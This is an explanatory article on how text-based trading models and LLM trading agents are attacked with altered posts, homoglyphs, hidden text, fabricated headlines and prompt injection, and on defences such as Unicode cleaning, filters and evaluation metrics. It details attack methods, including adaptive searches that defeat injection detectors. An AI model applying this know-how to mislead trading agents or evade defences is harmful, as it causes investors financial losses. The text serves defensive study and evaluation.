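# Defences for text-based trading models against manipulated posts and headlines

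## How posts become trades, and how altered text misleads the model

A text-based trading model turns posts or news, usually together with price data, into a price prediction or an order. Professional investors have used such models for years, and retail customers got something similar in 2026. The brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced agents that can analyse the market and trade for a customer around the clock, and reported that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May. Customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

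A model's feed is the stream of posts and headlines it receives. On a social network, anyone can write to it. An adversarial post is one that someone writes or alters to change the model's output. A trader who has sold a stock short (sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaper) might write one because they gain if a false story makes other people's programs sell.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) describes social media as the largest opening for attackers among the usual inputs, because it is high-volume and weakly curated. Few operators want to remove it, and the paper calls doing so often unrealistic, since signals from social platforms drive much of the performance of many stock strategies. Operators can instead keep the posts and limit the damage by cleaning the characters of a post, dropping suspicious-looking posts, training the model on attacked text, combining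 many posts so that a few carry little weight, checking a claim before acting on it, or capping the size of the trade. Which of these helps depends on how a post reaches the model and what the attacker changed in it.

### From a tweet to an order

StockNet, which Xu and Cohen introduced in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (2018), is a good example because its designers published every step and researchers have since used it as a target for attacks. Its input could be a tweet announcing that the mining company BHP will split off its non-core assets.

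The program finds the tweet by searching for a ticker symbol, here $BHP, and uses the same symbol to match the tweet to a company. An attacker who wants the model to read a post therefore only has to include the symbol. StockNet then groups tweets by trading day. Tweets posted from one trading day up to the next count towards the prediction for the later day, so weekend tweets count towards Monday's.

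To encode a tweet, the model turns each word into a list of 50 numbers. Two small recurrent networks then read the tweet word by word, each updating a running summary as it goes. One reads from the start of the tweet to the ticker symbol, and the other reads from the end back to the symbol. The model averages their two summaries to get the tweet's vector. Reading around the symbol matters because one tweet may mention several stocks.

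StockNet uses at most 40 tweets about a company per day and reads at most 30 tokens (words or similar units) of each. It represents each tweet as a vector and combines the vectors in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. Training sets the rule for the weights, so that tweets that look informative count for more. The calculation doesn't account for who posted a tweet or whether it is true.

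The program joins the day's text vector to recent prices: the last closing, high and low price, each relative to the close before it. It does this for every trading day in a five-day window, and the output is a probability that the stock will rise and a probability that it will fall. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, write the calculation in one line:

ŷ(t+1) = f( c(t−h), …, c(t) ; p(t−h), …, p(t) )

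Here c(t) is the set of posts on day t, p(t) is the price data, h is the number of days the model looks back, and ŷ(t+1) is the prediction for the next day, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. Xie and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the prices, since they come from public records, and that an attacker cannot add posts to past days, so the attacker can manipulate only c(t), the current day's posts.

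To turn predictions into trades, Xie and colleagues used a rule that buys every stock the model predicts will rise, splits the money equally among them, and sells after one day. The rule never bets that a stock will fall. If the account holds $12,000 and the model predicts that ten stocks will rise, $1,200 goes into each.

StockNet was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, at 58.23% of test cases against 50.89%, though Xu and Cohen note that 56% is generally considered a satisfying result. They also excluded the 38.72% of cases in which the price barely moved, which a live trader cannot identify in advance. A version that used only prices reached 54.96%, while one that used only tweets matched the full model's 58.23%, so text written by strangers supplied most of the advantage over guessing.

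Other systems replace the encoder with a sentiment model, which scores each headline as good or bad news, and then use the score in a price forecast. Newer trading agents prompt a large language model with the text and price indicators and ask it for a decision. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 academic designs for such agents, 14 of which take news as input.

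### What an attacker can change

Word substitution replaces a few words with near-synonyms to change how the model interprets a post without changing what it means to people. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the BHP tweet promised details that were "expected to be filled in", and the attack changed "filled" to "exercised". Adding a copy with that one change to the feed flipped StockNet's prediction from up to down. The model represents the new word with a different list of numbers, which changes the tweet's vector and moves the day's total past the threshold between up and down. A defender can train the model on such swaps, or combine posts in a way that limits how far any one of them can move the total.

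The published examples are rougher than the definition suggests, though. An investor would not write "exercised in". Another example changed "Top Buy Stocks" to "Top unsettled Stocks", which alters the meaning. A careful reader or a filter for odd phrasing might catch some of these.

Hidden and look-alike characters change the text a program receives without visibly changing what a person reads. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a". If a headline contains one, the program may no longer recognise the word. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarises an experiment in which one day of headlines altered in this way cut annual returns by up to 17.70 percentage points. The natural defence is to clean the text before the model reads it, and a loss of that size makes this worthwhile.

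A fabricated claim is an ordinary, readable sentence that reports an event that did not happen, like the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about explosions at the White House. It has no strange characters to clean or odd synonyms to reverse, so a model can interpret the sentence correctly and still trade on false information. The defender has to check who issued the claim and whether anyone else confirms it, and decide how much money to risk on it.

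*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes small edits to genuine financial news by reversing a trend, changing a figure, swapping one cause for another or shifting the time period. If a detector would flag the result, the program rewrites it in a news or academic style. In a test against a language-model agent trading Bitcoin, planted items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions differed from those it made on clean news.

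These edits change few words, but they are in effect fabricated claims, because the altered figures mislead human readers too. Training a model to ignore synonyms will not help against a wrong number. The 26.67% may also overstate what someone with only a posting account could achieve, because Liu and colleagues' program wrote a behavioural bias, such as overconfidence, into the agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the language model), which an outsider cannot normally change.

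The access an attacker needs depends on how the manipulated text enters the feed. In an edited-post attack, the attacker replaces an existing post with an altered version. In an added-post attack, which the literature calls a concatenation attack, the attacker adds a new post and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Twitter users cannot edit one another's tweets, so a stranger can only add posts, while editing requires a hacked account or control of the feed itself.

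Xie and colleagues tested both editing existing posts and adding new ones on StockNet, using the same one-word changes, and editing worked markedly better. A likely reason is that when a post is added, the genuine one stays in the feed and still influences the prediction. In much research on attacking text classifiers, the attacker can edit the input directly, so the reported success rates are a poor guide to what someone with a Twitter account can do to a trading model.

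### One quote tweet with one changed word

Xie and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on financial text models, and it remains the best-known. They used the StockNet dataset, which contains 57,533 tweets and daily prices for 88 stocks in nine industries from January 2014 to January 2016. From these they built 10,824 prediction cases and set aside 1,408 for testing. They attacked the StockNet model and two simpler classifiers, FinGRU and FinLSTM. The three models are not fully independent, because FinGRU uses StockNet's encoder for text and prices, and FinLSTM differs from FinGRU only in the type of recurrent layer.

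The attack takes the form of a quote tweet, which repeats somebody else's tweet under a new account. Since the copy carries the ticker and nearly all of the original's words, the collection step is likely to accept it as relevant. A program makes three choices: which tweet to copy, which word to change, and which replacement to pick from a list of words with similar meanings. In symbols, the altered posts are

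c′(t) = (1 − m·z)·c(t) + m·z·u·S(c(t))

where m marks the chosen tweets, z the chosen words and u the chosen replacements, and S(c(t)) holds the candidate synonyms. Budgets cap the number of tweets and words. In the main test both budgets were one, so the model received all of the day's genuine tweets plus a single copy with a single changed word.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers let the yes-or-no choices take values in between and used gradients, which show which small changes raise the model's error fastest. They then rounded the results to one tweet and one word. One version of the search, the joint solver, adjusts all three choices at once. The other, the alternating solver, handles them in turn and picks tweets and words by how much each raises the model's error.

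Xie and colleagues attacked only cases that the model had predicted correctly, and their attack success rate is the share of those cases that the model got wrong after the attack.

| Model | Random change | Joint solver | Alternating solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

With the better solver for each model, the attack succeeded in 16.4 to 19.7% of cases, against 4.5 to 11.9% for random changes. A copied tweet with a randomly chosen change overturned about one in eight of FinLSTM's correct predictions, which suggests that many of them were so close to the decision boundary that almost any change would flip them. When the researchers deleted a word instead of replacing it, their best search against FinLSTM succeeded in 12.1% of cases and random deletion in 11.9%, so optimisation added almost nothing.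 Larger attack budgets helped only slightly.

A success rate of one in six can reduce a model's predictions to chance, because the models have little accuracy to lose. Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for next-day predictions at about 60%. If a model at that level loses 16.8% of its correct calls and its wrong calls stay wrong, its accuracy falls to about 50%.

The study's best-known figure, an extra loss of $3,200 under attack, comes from a trading simulation. An investor starts with $10,000 and follows StockNet's predictions for about two years under the buy, hold and sell rule. The strategy loses money either way, leaving 75% of the starting sum without the attack and 43% with it. *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, from IBM Research, which employed several of the researchers, gives final sums of $7,000 and $3,800, which differ by the same amount. The extra loss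 built up over the whole period from many tweets, with a new quote tweet for each prediction under attack.

The experiment did not test whether an outsider could attack a live trading desk's model this way. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, told IBM Research that a manipulator needs no access to an investor's model or data, but both solvers used the victim model's own gradients, which an outsider does not have. An outsider would have to train a stand-in model and hope that a tweet that fools it also fools the target. Xie and colleagues list such black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, among the problems for future work.

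Testing the attack only on correct predictions also overstates its effect. An attacker cannot know which of today's predictions are correct until tomorrow's close, and attacking all of them would turn some wrong predictions into right ones.

The attacked models are also old. IBM Research acknowledged that these academic models were probably not used directly for trading, but said they were similar enough to real trading models that the same flaws might apply. They have since fallen behind the academic state of the art. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) outperformed StockNet on StockNet's own dataset, using a language model trained on tweets. Xie and colleagues tested no defences, so their percentages are for unprotected models.

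### When the model acts on the news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assume a much more limited attacker, who can only post text where the agent's news pipeline will pick it up. The attacker cannot see the model, its prompt or its code, and does not search for the best wording.

The target in this October 2026 study was a 130-line Python trading agent built around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent receives the price, technical indicators, its current position, its buying power and a block of news. It returns an instruction to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions, 6,750 of which make up the main comparison.

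That comparison sets fabricated information against instruction-style attacks, better known as prompt injection, in which the text tries to command the model instead of informing it. The fabricated side had 25 texts, covering five techniques:

- a false hard fact, such as the arrest of a chief executive
- a vague claim about market mood
- a one-sided selection of evidence
- a fake panel of technical indicators
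- several sources that appear to agree

The 20 texts on the instruction side told the agent, for example, to ignore its orders or accept a new authority. The study tested every text ten times on every stock. It counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares differed from the agent's decision without the attack.

Wang and Saxena found that fabricated information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while instruction-style attacks changed 14%. False hard facts worked best, changing 79.1%. Vague claims about mood, the weakest kind of fabrication, still changed 50.7%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest kind of instruction. Random variation does not explain the result, because the agent's decision never changed in 150 runs without an attack. These rates are not comparable with those of Xie and colleagues, who counted only correct predictions that became wrong, whereas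 Wang and Saxena counted any change.

Wang and Saxena appended each text under a label marking it as adversarial, which might be expected to reduce its effect. In a smaller test with 12 strong texts on three stocks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 34% of trials with the label and in 60% when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. The average also covers a wide range, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Much of this variation corresponds to what the agent would have done without the added text. Fabricated information changed 68% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held and 48% when it would have bought.

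The 14% is less reassuring than it looks, because one group of instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Without that group, the figure is 16.2%. The instructions were also simple, fixed texts. In their earlier *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena cite work in which commands planted in outside content still succeed against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. They also found a published trading agent that runs code written by its language model directly on the operator's machine, so a planted command could do more harm than placing a bad order.

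Still, the agent's job plausibly explains the gap between 62% and 14%. Its operator wants it to treat news as evidence and trade on it. An order to ignore previous instructions conflicts with that job, but a report that the chief executive has been arrested is the kind of input the job calls for. The agent can therefore follow its operator's instructions and still do what the attacker wants.

A classifier like StockNet learned only which patterns of words came before price rises and falls in 20,339 past cases. This is why replacing a word with a synonym can change its prediction, and why a false story should change the prediction only as far as similar words accompanied price moves in the training data. A large language model also has general knowledge of how an arrest, a takeover or a fraud inquiry affects a share price. That knowledge ought to make it less sensitive to a clumsy synonym,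 though neither study measured this. It doesn't protect the model against a false story that is clearly written.

Newer models react in much the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models 300 shares in a company and, in half the cases, one unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without the report but sold in 77% of the cases with it. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case with the report. The sell orders covered all or nearly all of the shares.

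A similar rumour of a regulatory investigation changed only 29% of decisions in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. That agent usually owned no shares, so it had little to sell, which probably explains the small effect. The same false sentence can appear to have a small or large effect depending on what the agent holds at the time.

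## What it means for a defence to work

An operator could defeat every adversarial post by having the model ignore posts. For StockNet, this would reduce the attack success rate to zero, and the price-only version is only about 3 percentage points less accurate than the full model. A defence is worth having only if it does better than removing the posts, so its designer has to measure both the harm it prevents and how much it worsens performance on days without an attack.

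### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of predictions a model gets right on unmanipulated input. StockNet beat random guessing by only 7.3 percentage points, so a defence that lowered its clean accuracy by 3 points would remove about 40% of its advantage.

Accuracy under attack is the same share while an attack is under way. For a model that predicts only up or down, it is

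a·(1 − s) + (1 − a)·r

where a is the clean accuracy, s is the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong, and r is the share of wrong predictions that it happens to make right. Xie and colleagues measured s but not r, because they attacked only correct predictions. That choice also affects their F1 scores (F1 is a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). Every model scores a perfect 1 before the attack, and StockNet scores 0.84 after it, which could give the impression that StockNet is an excellent predictor. A model with 60% accuracy falls to about 50% under their attack only if r is zero. If the attack corrects wrong predictions as often as it spoils right ones, accuracy falls to about 57%.

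How often attacks happen also matters. With r at zero, StockNet loses about 10 points on the predictions the attack reaches, while it would lose about 3 points on all predictions if it used only prices. On these figures, the undefended model beats the price-only version if attackers reach fewer than about a third of its predictions.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate after defence is the share of attack attempts that still change the model's output once the defence is in place. The rate depends on what the tester compares that output with. Wang and Saxena tried eight attacks on an agent that already owned the stock and recorded 0% success on all five stocks they tested. This was because the agent would have sold anyway and their measure counts only changes of decision, not because the agent was robust. A defence that makes an agent too cautious to trade can score well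 for a similar reason, unless the tester also checks what the defended agent does without an attack.

Random variation can make a defence look worse than it is. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, fed fabricated articles to a forecaster built on the language model Qwen. The forecaster put the probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 at 15% without the articles and 95% with five of them. Across the eligible questions, five articles flipped 74% of forecasts. When the forecaster read only publishers on an approved list, articles from obscure publishers flipped 14%. But 12 to 13% of its forecasts flipped even without an attack, so the defence had removed almost all of the attack's effect.

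The approved list also appeared not to reduce the forecaster's accuracy. The forecaster's Brier score, an error measure for probabilities where lower is better, was 0.250 without the list and 0.248 with it. However, answering 50% to every yes-or-no question also scores 0.25, so the forecaster had little accuracy for the list to reduce.

The way a tester presents the fake item can greatly change the result. Wang and Saxena compared a labelled report at the end of the feed with an ordinary-looking headline at the start, using three models besides GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 0% of trials with the report and 46% with the headline. The presentation made little difference to the other two models. GPT-4.1-mini changed its decision in 70% of trials with either one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 67% with the report and 72% with the headline.

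A benchmark that used only labelled attacks would have made Claude look immune. But the label and the position changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Separating their effects would take two more conditions, one with a labelled report at the top and one with an unlabelled report at the end. An operator also can't use this label as a defence, because they would first have to know which report is fake.

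### False alarms

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine posts or harmless runs that a defence wrongly blocks or alters. A low rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 posts are adversarial, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of genuine posts. It catches 9 adversarial posts and flags about 200 of the 9,990 genuine ones. Of the 209 or so flagged posts, only 4% are adversarial. In general, the share of flagged posts that are adversarial is

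p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

where p is the share of all posts that are adversarial, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. If half the posts in a laboratory test are adversarial, the same filter is right about 98% of the posts it flags. The filter is no better in the laboratory than on the live feed, but attacks are 500 times as common there.

A filter that catches 90% of fake reports may not be enough. If a single fake report can trigger a trade and the filter catches each one independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65%.

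The 2% is also an average over all genuine posts. Suppose that 100 of the 9,990 are breaking news and the filter flags half of those. If it flags only 1.5% of the rest, its overall rate is still about 2%, but it blocks half of the posts that the operator most wants to read.

Harris (2026), in *Frontier Financial Judgement*, shows how much the choice of harmless items can affect the false-positive rate. The study tested the judgement of 14 news-reading agents rather than a defence. Each agent received an article about an invented event, five recent genuine articles and two old company documents, and had to pick out new information that mattered to the company's value. Across all agents, the false-positive rate was 20.9% on the recent articles and 0.6% on the old documents. These rates are approximate because nobody checked every genuine article for important news. A tester who used only the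 old documents could have reported a rate close to zero for the same agents.

Accuracy on the invented events did not predict false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on them, but Claude flagged 34.9% of the recent genuine articles and GPT-5.4 flagged 7.1%.

Many filters give each post a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine posts. A single pair of attack-success and false-positive rates describes only one threshold, which the designer may have picked because it looks good. Suppose one filter lets 10% of attacks succeed at a false-positive rate of 8%, and another lets 20% succeed at a rate of 1%. These figures don't show which filter is better, because the second might stop nearly all attacks if its threshold were lowered until it also blocked 8% of genuine posts.

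A designer should report a curve that shows the attack success rate at every false-positive rate. The operator can then decide how many genuine posts they are willing to lose (about 100 per percentage point on a feed of 10,000) and compare defences at that false-positive rate. For trading agents, Wang and Saxena recommend measuring attack success after defence at a fixed false-positive rate on realistic news.

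### Money lost in a backtest

A backtest replays a trading strategy on historical prices, so a tester can run it with and without the attack and compare the final balances. This comparison is closest to what an operator cares about, but the result depends heavily on how prices moved.

Wang and Saxena ran their agent on six stocks for two months, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of borrowed money for each. A steady campaign of false good news left the accounts $1,309 richer on average than they would have been without it, because it made the agent buy while prices were rising. Much of that average came from the Micron account, which gained $4,904, while the Apple account lost $698. False bad news cost the accounts $309 on average. Judged by final balances alone, a defence against the false good news would have looked harmful, but that news also made the accounts riskier, deepening their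 largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

An attack can also fool the language model most of the time without causing large trading losses. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested two ways of altering headlines, look-alike characters and hidden text. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, these fooled FinBERT, an older model for financial sentiment, 67% and 99% of the time respectively. Annual returns fell by an average of only 3.67 percentage points, though the worst case was a loss of 17.70 points.

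Another problem with backtests is that the language model may have been trained on text about the test period. The same survey reports that the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of language-model trading agents fell by 51 to 62% when the agents were tested on dates after their training data ended. A backtest on earlier dates can therefore overstate how much profit a defence protects. The model might also dismiss a false report because its training data showed that the event never happened, which it couldn't do in live trading.

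### Attackers who know the defence

Results on all these measures depend on which attacks the test uses. A fixed attack consists of one or more texts written without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The two can give very different results. Lu and Zhang's approved list cut the flip rate to 14% when the fabricated articles came from obscure publishers, but when the articles carried a spoofed publisher name, the rate was 77%, compared with 74% without any defence.

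In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences this way. Some are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content from a language model, and the others are meant to stop the model from following instructions planted in the text it reads. The defences include special prompts, training on known attacks, separate detector models, and checks that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

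In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write new ones. In the version for agents, a language model wrote the texts and had up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

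| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
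| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search beat them in most scenarios. PIGuard resisted it best, though the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their small advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. GPT-5 Mini retained somewhat more protection, with Spotlighting cutting the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%.

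MELON also shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about this check. With that information, it found texts that had a different effect when the task was a summary, and it succeeded in 95%.

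The competition's results depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In one challenge, with GPT-5 Mini on a low reasoning setting behind Spotlighting, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. Yet human participants collectively broke all 29 of the scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of success, 500 attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Posting is nearly free, so an operator should care more about whether a campaign succeeds than about how often individual posts do.

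These percentages do not carry over directly to trading models. The attacks gave a language model instructions rather than false news, and the attacker could see how the defended system reacted. An outsider can't do that with a hedge fund's private model. But retail agents built on commercial models are easier to imitate, and an attacker could practise the attack on their own account. This might not take long. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, counting only scenarios where the attack search eventually succeeded.

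### A common test for trading agents

Wang and Saxena propose a test harness that would put every defence through the same attacks and harmless feeds. The defence sits between the feed and the agent and may use market data or other sources as well as the text. The harness reports the attack success rate after defence, the false-positive rate, and a curve plotting one against the other. It comes with an example defence that filters posts, gives each a trust score, and limits the trade when trust is low. Wang and Saxena do not report a curve for this or any other defence.

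Wang and Saxena's harness counts false positives on harmless runs from their earlier control test, which used the ordinary feeds of 15 stocks and repeated each ten times. The test did not specifically select days with genuine breaking news. A filter that blocked every report of an arrested chief executive could therefore record no false positives in the test and still block true reports in use. This gap is serious because a false report can read exactly like a true one, and Wang and Saxena want the false-positive rate measured on realistic news. A better test would include days when companies actually announced a takeover, lost a chief executive or came under investigation.

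The sample is also small. Repeating a feed ten times adds little information about other feeds, so there are effectively 15 cases. Even if a defence blocked none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

Wang and Saxena give two reference points: an undefended agent, with 61.7% attack success and no false positives, and a pipeline of several analyst agents, with 9.5% attack success and roughly no false positives. The two attack success rates come from different tests. The first test covers 15 stocks and counts changes in order size. The second covers eight stocks and counts only changes between buying, selling and holding, and the undefended agent's rate there was 75%. Wang and Saxena also write that a text-only filter would materially improve on the pipeline if it halved attack success with at most 5% false positives. This rule makes sense only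 if it means halving the pipeline's 9.5%, because halving 61.7% leaves about 31%, which is much worse than the pipeline.

Finally, the harness replays fixed texts. To meet Nasr and colleagues' standard, a designer would have to add a search that rewrites each false report until it gets past the defence, then draw the curve from the rewritten reports.

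## Cleaning characters and hidden markup before the model reads them

Input sanitisation rewrites a post into a standard, visible form before the model reads it. Unlike a filter, which removes suspicious posts from the feed, it repairs and keeps them. If someone has swapped one letter in a genuine headline about Tesla, a cleaning program restores the letter so the model can still use the headline.

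Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives each character its own number, called a code point. Programs process these numbers rather than the shapes people see, so they treat a homoglyph as unrelated to the letter it resembles. Some code points, such as the zero-width space, are invisible.

Researchers exploited this gap well before anyone tried it on a trading system. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an earlier attack in which zero-width characters made commercial tools such as Google Translate give wrong results. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues fooled text classifiers with look-alikes, invisible characters, characters that change the direction of text and characters that delete their neighbours. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which reused the method, it works mainly by disrupting tokenisation, the step that cuts text into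 units in the model's vocabulary. A strange character turns a familiar word into the wrong fragments or an "unknown" marker. Boucher and colleagues also suggested that a dishonest company could use the method to hide bad news in its filings from the search engines analysts rely on.

### The steps, and one name that goes through them

A headline from a web page arrives as HTML, which mixes text with formatting instructions. Some of these instructions can hide a passage from readers, and a program that only strips out the instructions keeps the hidden passage. The cleaner should therefore start by extracting only the text that a browser would show. It should also decode any characters that the HTML writes as numeric codes, because the later steps won't work properly until this is done.

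Next, the cleaner removes zero-width and direction characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, deletes everything in Unicode's "format" category. Deletion fully repairs a word that contains a zero-width space, but it can fail with direction characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes an attack that stores a passage backwards and adds a control character so that it displays the right way round. If the cleaner only deletes the control character, the model reads the passage backwards. The cleaner has to put the letters in the order shown on screen or flag the post.

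Unicode normalisation then replaces variant forms of a character with a standard one. For example, NFKC normalisation turns the single character "ﬂ" into the letters f and l, and full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones. After that, a look-alike table maps letters from other alphabets to the Latin letters they resemble.

The cleaner also flags words that mix scripts (writing systems such as Latin and Cyrillic). It has to check the text from before the look-alike table was applied, because applying the table removes the mixture. Finally, spelling correction compares any remaining unknown word with a dictionary or, for a trading model, a list of company names.

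Suppose an attacker alters the name Netflix in a headline and adds an invisible clause after it. The look-alike table in this example contains only letters from other scripts.

| Step | What the program has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Receive the headline | N, Cyrillic е, zero-width space, t, ligature ﬂ, vertical bar, x, then the hidden clause |
| Extract visible text | The same seven characters, without the clause |
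| Remove zero-width characters | N, Cyrillic е, t, ligature ﬂ, vertical bar, x |
| Normalise with NFKC | N, Cyrillic е, t, f, l, vertical bar, x |
| Map look-alikes | N, e, t, f, l, vertical bar, x |
| Flag mixed scripts | The same name, with a warning that it mixed Latin and Cyrillic |
| Correct spelling | Netflix |

### Why normalisation leaves Cyrillic letters alone

In the table, NFKC splits the ligature but doesn't change the Cyrillic "е". According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), normalisation merges only characters that the standard defines as equivalent, meaning that they represent the same abstract character. A ligature is a way of writing f and l, but the Cyrillic "е" is a different letter that looks like the Latin one. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, also notes that normalisation cannot give look-alikes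 the same code point.

Unicode deliberately gives look-alike letters from different scripts separate code points, and NFKC normalisation keeps them separate. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* gives the example of the Latin "B" and the Greek capital beta, which look the same in most fonts but have different lower-case forms, "b" and "β". If they shared a code point, a program could not tell which lower-case letter to use. NFKC alone therefore does not protect against look-alike Cyrillic letters in a company name.

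The Consortium publishes a separate table of look-alikes, with about 6,565 entries. In the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), a program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for a piece of text. It splits accented letters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group, and splits accents again. Two strings X and Y are confusable if

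skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The word "paypal" in Latin letters and the same word with a Cyrillic "а" have the same skeleton, so the program recognises them as look-alikes.

Feeding these skeletons to a trading model would be a mistake, because the table maps the digit 1 to the letter l, which would turn "Q1 profit up 11%" into "Ql profit up ll%". The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization'" of names. Skeletons are meant for comparison, so a trading program can compute the skeleton of each word in a headline and compare it with the skeletons of the names of the companies it trades. When a word's skeleton matches a company's but its spelling differs, the program replaces the word with the company's real name and leaves the rest of the headline unchanged.

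*Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026) attacked nine detectors of AI-written text and then cleaned the input. Rewriting whole texts with the full Unicode table undid 98.0% of the character substitutions, compared with 61.8% for a hand-picked table of 47 pairs. But the detectors did not recover with the full table, and four of them wrongly flagged more human writing as AI-written even when it had not been attacked. The short table caused no extra false positives. The full table probably did worse because it also rewrites ordinary characters, which damages the text the detectors receive.

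The order of normalisation and look-alike mapping matters for only a few characters. In February 2026, a developer, paultendo, compared the two methods in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Order can matter for the old-fashioned long s, "ſ", because it normalises to "s" but looks more like "f". *DeBERTa-ConPara* applies its look-alike table before normalising.

### One altered day in fourteen months

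Rizvani and colleagues measured what happens to a trading system that skips these cleaning steps. Their system trades ten large US stocks: Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil. A neural network forecasts each stock's next-day price from its last 50 days of prices and volumes. A language model matches each headline from the news vendor Refinitiv to a stock, then scores it from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news).

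The system averages the scores over each day and then over seven days, and combines the result with the price forecast:

Σ = w₁·Δ + w₂·s

Here Δ is the forecast change in price as a share of today's price, s is the averaged sentiment, and the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1. The system buys if Σ is above a threshold, sells the stock short if Σ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. Orders go through the next morning, with trading costs deducted.

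Rizvani and colleagues ran the system on real data from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. With FinBERT as the language model, it earned 19.22%. A version that used only prices earned 7.9%, so using news added about 11 percentage points to the return.

In each attacked run, the researchers altered only the headlines about one stock on one day. They repeated this for every stock and day with each of two attacks, making about 8,000 combinations. The homoglyph attack replaced Latin letters in the company's name with similar-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the system could not tell which stock the headline was about. The hidden-text attack added a short clause of bad news that a browser would not display.

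On 1 August 2024, for example, the system received nine headlines about Nvidia and normally matched eight of them to the stock. After the homoglyph attack it matched none, so although their sentiment scores hardly changed, they no longer counted towards Nvidia. The hidden clause did not affect the matching, but it turned seven of the nine scores from positive to negative and lowered the other two, which were already negative.

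| FinBERT, all stocks and days | Homoglyphs | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% not matched to their stock | 65.6% changed from good to bad news or the reverse |
| Mean change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

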